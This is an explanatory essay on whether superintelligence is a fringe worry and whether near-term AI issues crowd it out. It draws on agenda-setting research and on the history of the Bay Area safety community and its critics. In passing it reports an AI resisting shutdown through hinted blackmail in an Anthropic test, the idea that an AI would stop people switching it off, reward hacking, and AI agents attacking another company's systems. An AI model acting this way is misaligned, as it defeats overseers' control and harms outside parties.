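# Superintelligence as a fringe concern, and whether near-term AI issues crowd it out

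## The claims in dispute and how public issues compete for attention

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The term has no agreed threshold, so people who argue about how close it is are often arguing about what would count. Some AI researchers fear that nobody could control such a system. They describe the danger as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. (Extinction gets the headlines, but a future in which people survive with no say over what happens to them would qualify too.)

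For years, much of the press and many politicians treated superintelligence as the worry of a small circle around San Francisco. Ordinary politics dealt with other questions about AI, such as who owns the text and pictures companies train it on, whose jobs it will take and how much electricity it uses. The worry's fringe reputation was out of date by autumn 2026, when polls found that majorities of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity.

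People still disagree about whether worries about superintelligence and worries about near-term AI issues draw attention from each other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe two narratives that often appear as rivals. In one, AI systems advance until they escape human control. Its most prominent statement came in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The other narrative concerns existing harms, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation.

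### Why "near" and "long" are poor labels

Near-term issues are AI problems already felt or in dispute: copyright, jobs, bias, corporate influence and energy costs. Long-term issues are problems expected from far more capable AI, above all loss of control. These labels are conventional, but they no longer describe the timing well. Some forecasters expect the "long-term" systems within years, possibly before the courts resolve a copyright suit filed today, while a power station built for a data centre will run for decades. Hoes and Gilardi asked survey respondents how likely various outcomes of AI, including catastrophic ones, were within ten years.

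Near-term and long-term harms are better distinguished by the kind of evidence for them. Near-term harms can be documented through victims, lawsuits or electricity bills, while long-term ones rest on an argument about systems that nobody has built yet. The distinction is still imprecise, because some near-term harms could lead to disaster. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Hoes and Gilardi cite on this point, separates a "decisive" existential catastrophe from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms build up until society can no longer absorb them.

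### Four claims that people run together

Participants in this argument often defend one claim with evidence for another, so it helps to pull them apart.

The claim that superintelligence is a fringe concern is about how many people, and which people, worry about it at a given time. It can be true of a parliament in 2022 and false of voters in 2026. It has no bearing on whether the worry is justified.

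The claim that near-term issues crowd out superintelligence is causal. It means that a rise in attention to near-term issues causes a fall in attention to superintelligence. A committee that spent a year on copyright and never discussed superintelligence is not necessarily an example, because it might have ignored superintelligence even with nothing else to discuss.

The distraction hypothesis is the reverse claim, that talk of existential risk reduces attention to AI's present harms. *Nature* endorsed it in a 2023 editorial. Critics often add that the distraction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a speculative future than answer for current products. Evidence against the distraction hypothesis does not refute the crowding-out claim. Even if reading about extinction leaves people just as worried about bias, a year of stories about bias could still make them less worried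 about extinction, because a large topic can displace a small one much more easily than the reverse.

Finally, some people claim that media framing decides what political elites worry about. Framing means presenting an issue through selected aspects, such as treating AI as a question of economics, ethics or survival. "Political elites" here means legislators, ministers, senior officials and their staff, but not company executives. The claim belongs to research on agenda-setting, the process by which coverage or events affect which issues the public or politicians treat as important. It is a strong claim because "decides" rules out any influence from briefings, lobbyists, constituents or a lawmaker's own reading. Politicians can also influence the media, as when a senator calls a hearing on AI and news outlets cover it.

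### Worry, rank, volume and share

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring two different things, concern and salience. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a particular issue. Salience is how high the issue ranks among everything a person or institution has to attend to. An issue can rate high on one and low on the other. For example, a man may tell a pollster that he is very worried about losing control of AI and then, just as sincerely, name the cost of living as the country's biggest problem.

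Pollsters usually measure salience with that second question, about the most important problem facing the country. Mueller (1996), writing about American attitudes to foreign affairs, pointed out that this question makes issues compete with each other. Respondents choose from everything in the news, and although they may name more than one problem, the wording does not encourage it, so an issue that everybody ranks fourth will score close to zero.

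News coverage has its own two measures, volume and share. Suppose newspapers print 1,000 articles about AI in one year, 60 of which discuss existential risk. AI later becomes a much bigger story.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| All articles on AI | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| On existential risk | 60 | 150 |
| On everything else about AI | 940 | 2,850 |
| Existential risk's share of AI coverage | 6% | 5% |

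The number of stories about superintelligence has risen to 2.5 times its old level, but their share of all AI stories has fallen from 6% to 5%. The share fell only because other AI stories grew slightly faster, to about three times their old level. People who believe in crowding out will point to the falling share, while those who don't will point to the rising volume.

A third person could divide by the total number of news articles. Suppose the same newspapers print 100,000 articles a year on all subjects. Then existential risk went from 0.06% of all news to 0.15%, more than doubling its share. Someone who thinks existential risk competes with copyright for a slot reserved for AI stories should use its share of AI coverage, while someone who thinks it competes with football and the budget should use its share of all news.

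None of these figures shows causation either. That would require an estimate of how many existential-risk articles newspapers would have printed if other AI stories had not multiplied. The number might have been 180 if existential risk had kept its old 6% share, which would mean that near-term issues crowded out 30 articles. But the boom in ordinary AI news may have been what got editors interested in existential risk. Without it, they might have printed only 80 articles, which would mean that near-term issues led to 70 extra. Choosing between these estimates requires a theory of how attention works, and social scientists have offered several.

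### Downs: issues rise and fade

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, tried to explain why Americans had suddenly become interested in pollution. Their attitudes had changed much faster than the environment. He proposed that public attention to most domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages.

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts or interest groups, but the public hardly notices. Then a dramatic series of events or some other trigger alarms the public, which is also euphorically confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people slowly realise that a real solution would take a lot of money and some sacrifice, partly because the arrangements that cause the problem also benefit people. Downs's example was the car, which produces smog and congestion but which millions of people like owning. Interest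 then declines as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually entering its own stage of alarm and drawing people away. In the last stage, the issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

Governments may set up agencies and programmes while public concern is high, and these tend to survive after it fades. A problem that has been through the cycle therefore gets more attention and effort on average than one that never has. Hogwood (1985) checked a related point against the records of American government organisations and found that organisational activity peaked during or just after the peak of public concern.

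Competition plays a modest part in this account, since a rival issue only speeds up a decline that begins with cost and boredom. So if attention to superintelligence jumped after some warning and then fell, the fall alone would not be evidence that copyright or energy prices caused it, because attention might have fallen anyway.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these tend to share three features to some degree. A minority suffers from the problem much more than most people do; the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority; and the problem is not intrinsically exciting, or no longer is. Superintelligence fits this description awkwardly. AI clearly benefits powerful groups, but nobody is suffering from superintelligence yet, and if the pessimists are right, everybody would suffer at once. The end of the world is also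 an exciting subject, though probably less so with repetition. Critics complain that Downs ignored how linked issues can raise or suppress attention to one another, and that attention sometimes lasts. Both criticisms matter for AI, where nearly all the issues are linked.

### Hilgartner and Bosk: limited room in each arena

In the "public arenas" model of the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), social problems compete for scarce public attention. The arenas are the media and other places where people discuss and define these problems, and each has a finite "carrying capacity". For example, a newspaper's front page has limited space and a legislative committee has a limited number of sitting days. A problem needs sustained drama to keep its place. Success in one arena can lead to success in others, until capacity and competition stop the spread.

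Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the hierarchy that results when public problems compete for attention: a few reach "celebrity status", more get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. In these terms, a "fringe" issue is one at the bottom, or one in the middle that a small community keeps alive.

Hilgartner and Bosk also expected that, as problems compete, promoters would redefine a problem to get it into an arena or keep it there, producing successive waves of definitions. This complicates any count of articles or speeches, because the same worry about losing control of AI could come back as a national security or child safety issue, and a search for "superintelligence" would miss it.

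In Hilgartner and Bosk's model, people also attend first to problems that affect them directly and have only limited "surplus compassion" for the rest. This suggests that existential risk is at a disadvantage. An illustrator who has stopped getting commissions has a personal stake in the copyright dispute. Human extinction would affect her too, but the risk of it has not yet changed her life.

Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) argued in *AIDS in the 1980s* that the arenas model is compatible with Downs's stages, because issues move through the stages, or stall, depending on how they fare in the competition for attention. Downs's cycle describes how attention to an issue changes over time, and competition helps explain those changes.

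### Zhu: attention as a zero-sum game

The communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu gave the most exact version of the competitive view. His *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992) held that agenda-setting is a zero-sum game, in which one issue rises at the expense of others. He divided the public agenda into five agendas, those of interest groups, the media, the audience, individual policymakers and policy itself, which he thought budgets measure best. Each has limited capacity, which shrinks from the first to the last. A network newscast of the time, for example, had room for 12 to 15 stories in about 22 minutes, excluding advertisements.

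Zhu argued that the audience's capacity is the most important limit, and that it does not grow when outlets such as cable channels and newsletters make room for more news. The argument would also apply to the internet, which has since made room for vastly more. When survey respondents could name as many important issues as they wanted, they named four or five on average.

His model predicts the change in an issue's salience from one period to the next:

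$$\Delta P_t = b\sum_i (M_{t-1} \times Q_{i,t-1}) - c\sum_i (N_{i,t-1} \times P_{t-1})$$

*P* is the salience of the main issue, measured as the percentage of people who name it as the most important problem, and *M* is the amount of coverage it gets. *Q* and *N* are the salience and coverage of each competing issue *i*. All the terms on the right come from the previous period. The first sum is recruitment, in which people who had been thinking about something else shift to the main issue because of news about it. The second is defection, in which people shift away from the main issue because of news about its competitors. The coefficients *b* and *c* give the strength of each effect.

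In a made-up example, 10% of people name issue A and 20% name issue B, there are 30 stories a week on A and 60 on B, and both coefficients are 0.001. A gains 0.001 × 30 × 20, or 0.6 percentage points, and loses 0.001 × 60 × 10, also 0.6. Its share holds steady with half as much coverage as B because fewer people can leave A than can switch to it. If the stories on B double to 120, A's losses rise to 1.2 points, so B crowds it out by 0.6 points in the first week even though A's own coverage has not changed.

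If one accepts the equation, it also determines which measure of coverage matters. With two issues and equal coefficients, salience stops changing when the ratio *P* to *Q* equals the ratio *M* to *N*. An issue's share of the audience therefore settles at its share of the coverage, whatever the total volume. In the earlier example, existential risk would fall from 6% of the attention people give to AI to 5%, despite its 90 extra articles. But this holds only if the audience for AI news is fixed. If people can turn to AI from other topics, such as football and the budget, the relevant share is the one that more than doubled.

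Zhu tested the model on three issues between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. He counted reports on the front page of the *New York Times* and on the evening news of the three big American networks, and compared them with 16 national polls. The deficit and the war competed for attention, as he had expected. Deficit news drew people's attention away from the war, mainly around the government shutdown of October 1990. War news drew it away from the deficit, first after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as the allied build-up made fighting look imminent. The two effects were similar in size, with coefficients of 0.53 and 0.47.

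News about the deficit and the war, however, increased the number of people who named the recession as the top problem. Zhu's explanation was that reporters covering those two stories often speculated about the damage to the economy, so the same coverage also drew attention to the recession.

Zhu counted four of his six relationships as support for the zero-sum rule, which is generous. Two of the four, the effects of recession news on the other issues, were in the predicted direction but not statistically significant, while the two exceptions were significant. The data were also thin, because Zhu produced his 48 weekly observations from only 16 polls by interpolating linearly between them. He acknowledged that totals for the whole population cannot show whether any individual moved from one issue to another. The study gives equally decent evidence that two big stories can displace each other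 and that a third can gain from both.

### The finite pool of worry and the pandemic

Salience is a ranking, so when one issue rises, another must fall. It would be a much stronger finding if worry itself worked that way. The psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed the idea of a "finite pool of worry", and Elke Weber made it familiar in research on climate change. The idea is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. If they are right, a woman who becomes frightened for her job would become less frightened of superintelligence, even if a pollster asked her only about superintelligence.

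Covid-19 offered an unusually large natural test of the theory, with climate change as the long-term worry. The British Psychological Society noted that early research in the United States and Britain, based on small samples, had indicated that the virus might be pushing out concern about the climate. A bigger study pointed the other way. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. According to Local News Matters' *Does climate change concern drop during a global pandemic* (2021), the team had begun by studying beliefs about fracking and then realised that they had a survey from before the pandemic to compare with.

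They found little evidence that climate concern had diminished. In June 2020, a few months into the pandemic, respondents as a group even judged climate change to be a bigger threat than COVID-19. After the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, concern about climate change had seemed to give way to other worries.

Oleg Smirnov, a political scientist at Stony Brook University, studied Twitter instead and reached the opposite conclusion. According to TBR News Media's *D. None of the Above*, he compared climate discussion in 2020 and 2021 with 2019, the last year before Covid. As cases and deaths rose, tweets about climate change became less negative and expressed less fear and anger, which Smirnov took as support for the finite pool.

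These results conflict less than they seem to. Evensen and colleagues measured concern by asking people directly about climate change. Smirnov measured what people chose to write about, and in what mood, which is closer to salience. People could easily have kept worrying about the climate while tweeting about the pandemic, and Evensen's team thought that attention on Twitter had probably waned. Both designs have limits. Everybody in the British panel lived through the pandemic, so there was no comparison group, and if climate concern had been rising before Covid, that rise could have hidden a loss caused by the pandemic. Twitter users are not representative of the public. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress among young people, calls the evidence for the finite pool mixed. It cites studies in which climate worry dropped during the pandemic and others in which it dropped during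 armed conflicts.

On balance, the climate research better supports the claim that issues compete for attention than the claim that they compete for worry. But climate change had been in the news for three decades by 2020, and people had settled views on it. People have had much less time to form views on superintelligence, and other issues may displace a newer worry more easily.

### When one worry feeds another

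Worries about the same technology may instead rise together. Few people can assess the risk of losing control of an AI system on its merits, so most are more likely to rely on general impressions of whether the companies are honest, whether the government is keeping up, and whether the machines do what their makers intend. A story about a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a teenager damages all three impressions. Someone who reads it may come away more worried about superintelligence, even though the article never mentioned it. Economists would call such worries complements rather than substitutes.

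Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, proposed a general framework for this kind of spread. They sought to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause strong public concern and large effects on society and the economy. They argued that hazards interact with psychological, social and cultural processes that can amplify or dampen the public response. The framework therefore does not guarantee that AI worries will reinforce each other, but it does explain how an event can raise concern well beyond the harm it caused.

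Zhu's recession is a small example of the same thing. Zhu also mentioned a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, which found that coverage of each either had no effect on coverage of the others or reinforced it. This makes sense because a reporter can hardly write about one sexually transmitted disease without mentioning the rest, whereas the deficit and the Gulf War had little in common and competed for space on the same front page. AI issues look more like the diseases. The most direct evidence on AI comes from experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, who found no consistent sign that headlines about existential risk reduce concern about immediate harms.

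A lawmaker may grow more worried about every aspect of AI, though, and still have time for only one AI bill this session. Zhu quotes the political scientist Robert Eyestone's remark that politicians "often prefer to deal with one problem at a time". So near-term issues could raise public concern about superintelligence and also push it off a committee's schedule.

### What each account predicts for AI

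The accounts differ on what a month of heavy near-term AI news would do to the salience of superintelligence and to concern about it. Such a month might include a big copyright ruling and a jump in electricity bills near data centres, but nothing new about superintelligence.

| Account | Salience of superintelligence | Concern about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Downs's cycle | Falls if the issue is past its peak, with or without the new stories | Drifts down through boredom or discouragement |
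| Public arenas | Falls where room is short, such as front pages and committee schedules | No firm prediction |
| Zhu's zero-sum model | Falls as coverage of the rivals grows | No prediction |
| Finite pool of worry | Falls | Falls |
| Worries as complements | Holds steady or rises | Rises |

Measuring concern is the clearest way to distinguish the last two rows. Researchers would need to ask the same people how worried they are about superintelligence before and after the burst of news, using a question that does not make them choose between issues. A drop in worry would favour the finite pool, and a rise would favour complements. If worry did not change but fewer people named superintelligence as the top problem, that would favour Zhu or Hilgartner and Bosk.

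Downs's account differs from the others in when it predicts attention will fade. If interest in superintelligence falls at about the same rate after every alarm, regardless of how much other AI news there is, then competing issues are not causing the decline. They are if interest falls only in months when other AI news is heavy. Downs also expected a problem to keep some of the attention it gained, so attention during each lull should stay above its level before the first alarm.

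Distinguishing Zhu's account from Hilgartner and Bosk's requires comparing several arenas at once. Zhu argued that the audience's attention is the tightest limit, so more pages and more hearings would not make room for more issues. If each arena has its own limit, as Hilgartner and Bosk argued, superintelligence could lose its place on a crowded committee schedule but keep it on a website with unlimited space.

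All these tests depend on correctly identifying which subjects compete for attention. Copyright and superintelligence might both gain attention for years because AI as a whole is drawing it from other subjects, and start to compete with each other only when that growth stops. A study would have to count stories on subjects other than AI to detect the first process, and separate AI stories by issue to detect the second.

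## Why superintelligence was seen as a concern of San Francisco thinkers

The worry about superintelligence began outside San Francisco. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines grew more efficient. Five years later the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He was then working in Oxford and at a computer laboratory in Berkshire.

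Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people could, and that one could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later readers have mostly worried about that condition, but Good wanted such a machine built soon. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of one.

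In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vinge quoted Good's passage and made superhuman intelligence the essence of what he called the Singularity. Grba (2025) recounts in *Insidious Imaginaries* that Vinge and other futurists developed Good's intelligence explosion into a vision of irreversible change in which humans and machines would merge, to the benefit of both. People still saw the idea as mostly good when it reached California.

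### How the worry settled around San Francisco Bay

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He then came to fear that superintelligent systems could endanger humanity, a possibility that AI scientists largely ignored at the time. In 2005 the institute began operating in Silicon Valley and shifted its focus to this danger. The next year it held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford, with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. The *San Francisco Chronicle* described the event as a "Bay Area coming-out party" for transhumanism, the movement to improve human bodies and minds through technology. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

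Much of the discussion took place online, especially on LessWrong, a forum for "rationalists", who try to reason more accurately and had gathered around Yudkowsky's long blog posts. They developed most of the vocabulary that the debate still uses. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a critical essay published in *Noema* magazine in December 2025, O'Sullivan discusses two of their ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and moral values are independent, so a very clever machine need not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any ultimate goal would lead an AI to seek power and resources. O'Sullivan compares this work to medieval theology, though he grants that it clarified questions about control that later informed more grounded research.

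The rationalists found allies, and eventually funding, among effective altruists, who try to work out where a donation or a career would do the most good. If a small chance of extinction outweighs a great deal of ordinary suffering, preventing extinction is a good use of either. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt writes that the two movements overlap so much that their members struggle to tell them apart. She names three main funders: the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who later went to prison. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funded, awarded MIRI nearly $10 million in two grants in 2019 and 2020. Tallinn co-founded both a research centre at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group. Both men also invested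 early in Anthropic, the AI company. A reporter who looked into who funded a think tank, a campaign or a company could easily find the same two men.

Personal ties also helped make superintelligence look like a concern of San Francisco thinkers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, claimed in 2024 that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. His examples, which Weiss-Blatt reproduces, were mostly personal connections. One co-founder of DeepMind, the London laboratory, had been an early LessWrong poster, another had spoken at the Singularity Summit, and a co-founder of OpenAI had attended a rationalist workshop in 2015. Habryka had an obvious interest in making his influence look large, but Weiss-Blatt, a critic, agrees with him about who knew whom.

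Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied this network as an "epistemic community", a group that shares moral convictions and ideas about what counts as knowledge. They found that it reproduced itself through career advice, web forums, AI forecasting, prize competitions and its own research papers. Academic journals, where members would have had to persuade strangers, played a smaller part. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps gave up some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points to the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, which leaves outsiders little they can check.

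The most influential statement of the worry nevertheless came from Oxford. According to Aeon's *Will humans be around in a billion years or a trillion*, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Bostrom also had ties to the network. He had encountered the ideas as a young transhumanist, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), and organized material that might never have survived outside a "half-crazy Internet ecosystem".

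The concern then quickly gained respectable supporters. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) reports that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell co-wrote a widely noticed article in 2014, many AI experts signed an open letter on keeping AI beneficial, and Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) says that several thousand AI researchers signed principles from a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. Yet the field remained small. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still called AI safety "a nascent research community" and noted that it had no independent conference.

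### NPR visits Berkeley twice

In January 2011, Martin Kaste of the American broadcaster NPR profiled the Singularity Institute, which then occupied four apartments in downtown Berkeley and was trying to prepare for a machine that might decide to get rid of people. He returned to the organisation 14 years later for *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (Kaste, 2025). The programme's host introduced the new report by remarking that the idea had been science fiction in 2011.

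By 2025 Berkeley had a cluster of people working on the problem, and the institute had given up on solving it. Its president, Nate Soares, told Kaste that he had spent about ten years trying to make AI go well and that it had gone poorly. He and Yudkowsky had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they ask humanity to stop. Across the bay in San Francisco, Kaste met the founder of an app that used AI to swipe through dating profiles. When asked, the founder put the probability of doom at about 50% and smiled, because he thought nobody could do anything about it.

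The people who didn't fit the stereotype show that by 2025 living near MIRI was a poor guide to how worried a person was about superintelligence. James Miller, an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts, had put off risky brain surgery because he expected AI either to end civilisation within a few years or to offer him a safer treatment. Two members of the student AI safety club at Berkeley, a short walk from Soares's office, told Kaste that they weren't focused on doom. One worried more that AI was doing students' thinking for them.

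Kaste started from the same office for both programmes, so they can't show how far the worry had spread. They do suggest that the reputation lasted because journalists who want to hear about superintelligence look for the people who have talked about it longest, and those people are in Berkeley.

### Objections to where the idea came from

Critics have given several reasons for dismissing the worry, some about whether superintelligence is dangerous and others only about whether to trust the people who say it is.

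In July 2023 the *Washington Post* published an article on how students at elite universities had become fixated on an AI apocalypse. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) quotes the article's description of existential risk from AI as "purely hypothetical" and derived from "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". Whether the idea came from the fringes has no bearing on its truth. The objection about thought experiments is relevant, because they can show that something is conceivable without showing that it is likely.

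The usual reply is that nobody can observe a superintelligence before somebody builds one, and that waiting for better evidence might mean waiting too long. Researchers have also begun to test some of the thought experiments. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning the philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. One of its five problems is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers can study that in weak systems today, which provides some evidence beyond hypotheticals, though it doesn't show that a much stronger system would escape control.

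The *Post* also quoted critics who thought the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, makes this case most fully. He traces speculation about AI to science fiction and to fantasies of omnipotence and immortality, and repeats an old joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks". *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier research on "implicitly religious" thought experiments at LessWrong, the best known of which imagines a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on a harsher account by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who connect the AI safety movement to a second wave of the eugenics tradition through transhumanism and related beliefs.

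People who have built their friendships and careers around the end of the world may be poor judges of the evidence for it, so outsiders are right to check their reasoning more carefully. But a real threat can also resemble religious prophecy or a disaster film, as an asteroid on course for Earth would.

Grba also objects on substance, seeing no reason why software that optimises for a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's case doesn't depend on this, because instrumental convergence treats power as a means. A system whose only goal was to cure a disease would have a use for more computers and a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if ruling was not one of its goals. Grba's complaint that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would arise is harder to answer.

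### Objections to who profits and who pays

In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared warnings of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand, and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, goes further. He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power" and observes that the people building the systems are often the ones who prophesy it most loudly.

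O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman, and he returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's staff and backers set aside the talk of saving humanity once it got in the way of business. This is a fair reason to discount what AI companies say about their own motives, but it isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would do. For that, it makes sense to turn to more reliable sources. There are plenty, including Wiener and Good, who had no AI company to promote, and Soares, who wants the companies to stop.

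Not all AI firms act as if fear of AI were good for business. The Philadelphia Inquirer's April 2026 report *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes political action committees, backed by Meta and OpenAI, that attack the AI safety community as "doomers" who impede American progress. In the same report, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories, but he admitted a real risk that many of them are "too cozy" with the companies.

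Critics also disagree about how the fear affects policy. *Nature*'s editors thought it would weaken regulation, while Weiss-Blatt blames it for a wave of strict bills. Both could be right if frightened politicians pass the wrong rules, such as strict limits on future models that leave current products alone.

Weiss-Blatt's main complaint is that news outlets quote warnings of catastrophe without mentioning the movements or donors behind them. The Future of Life Institute, for example, received more than half a billion dollars from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021, and she thinks readers should know that when it lobbies for regulation. In her view, journalists should ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

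By 2026 some of the money was going directly into publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley that required online creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British campaign group, had received just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million.

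A paid message can still be true, as health departments' advertisements against smoking show. But the number of alarming videos is unreliable evidence that alarm is spreading by itself, because a campaign paid for some of them. Sponsorship also buys exposure more reliably than it buys belief. Hank Green, a popular science presenter who made a paid episode with ControlAI, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

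A different story in the report should bother advocates more. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot, faced with being switched off, hinted that it might use blackmail to prevent this. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

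### Objections to the forecast itself

Other critics argue that superintelligence is unlikely, at least soon, rather than questioning motives. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that the forecasts rest on several questionable assumptions: that more data and computing power will keep producing better systems, that companies can keep finding the data and paying for the computers, that someone will fix the tendency of statistical methods to invent facts and fail in unfamiliar situations, and that those methods can match the full range of human intelligence.

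This affects how likely the claim is to be true, because a forecast that depends on several assumptions is less likely to be right than any one of them. If there are four assumptions, and each has a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. At 30% each, it is about 0.8%.

The calculation is too harsh in treating every assumption as necessary, since the failure of some would rule out only one route to superintelligence. If statistical methods reach a limit, researchers may find others, as O'Shaughnessy himself allowed when he wrote that fundamental breakthroughs might be needed. Several of his points are therefore more about when superintelligence might arrive than whether it can. Forecasters have a poor record on timing. O'Sullivan points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple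 of decades since the mid-twentieth century.

The computer scientist Newport made the bluntest version of the argument in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published in September 2026 after Anthropic employees had warned publicly that AI could kill billions of people. He wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether one is possible. If it is, he argued, it is "many, many key technical innovations away", and making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. The companies answer that their models will eventually design better ones. Newport dismisses this as a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s, when Good proposed it.

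If Newport is right, the warning is wrong about today's systems. But if nobody knows how to build superintelligence, he can't be very sure how far away it is. One of his readers made a similar objection in the comments, arguing that AI had "completely solved" a hard reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 in September after scoring under 2% early in the year. Another reader replied that such tests measure knowledge rather than raw intelligence. If so, a high score is weak evidence about how many breakthroughs are still missing.

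Newport's practical conclusions are closer to those of the people he mocks than his title suggests. He thinks the pursuit of superintelligence makes companies reckless, citing OpenAI's experiments in the summer of 2026, in which its AI agents attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. He expects more "cyber mayhem" from the laboratories and wants somebody to intervene.

### Price's "big bang, low bar"

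The philosopher Huw Price gave the most careful reply to this dismissal. He thought *Nature*'s editors had overlooked a basic rule of risk management.

1. The more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.
2. Human extinction would be about as disastrous as a failure can get.
3. The probability at which people may ignore it is therefore extremely low.
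4. Some of AI's leading scientists think that the risk is real, and the probabilities they give are far above that level.
5. Anyone who wants to set the worry aside must therefore be almost certain that those scientists are wrong.

The first step has a simple mathematical form, which Price doesn't spell out. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that has probability *p*. On average the precaution is worth taking when

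$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

As *L* grows, the bar on the right falls.

To get a sense of how much risk might be acceptable, Price starts with the space shuttle *Challenger*. It exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather would make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per launch, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. For a risk to eight billion people, Price suggests that even commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights is a very crude upper limit on what would be acceptable.

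The pessimistic figure from the previous calculation gives superintelligence only a 0.8% chance of arriving. If it then has a one in a hundred chance of ending in catastrophe, the combined risk is about 1 in 12,000, some 800 times Price's limit. Even if all of O'Shaughnessy's doubts are reasonable, they would not justify ignoring the danger.

For step 4, which relies on expert opinion, Price cites Stuart Russell, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. The BBC invites one eminent thinker a year to give these lectures, and Price remarks that this is "a long way from the fringes, by anybody's standards". He accepts that other major figures disagree with Russell. But he argues that the two sides don't have to meet the same standard, because mistakes in one direction are much worse, just as the prosecution in a criminal court has to meet a higher standard than the defence.

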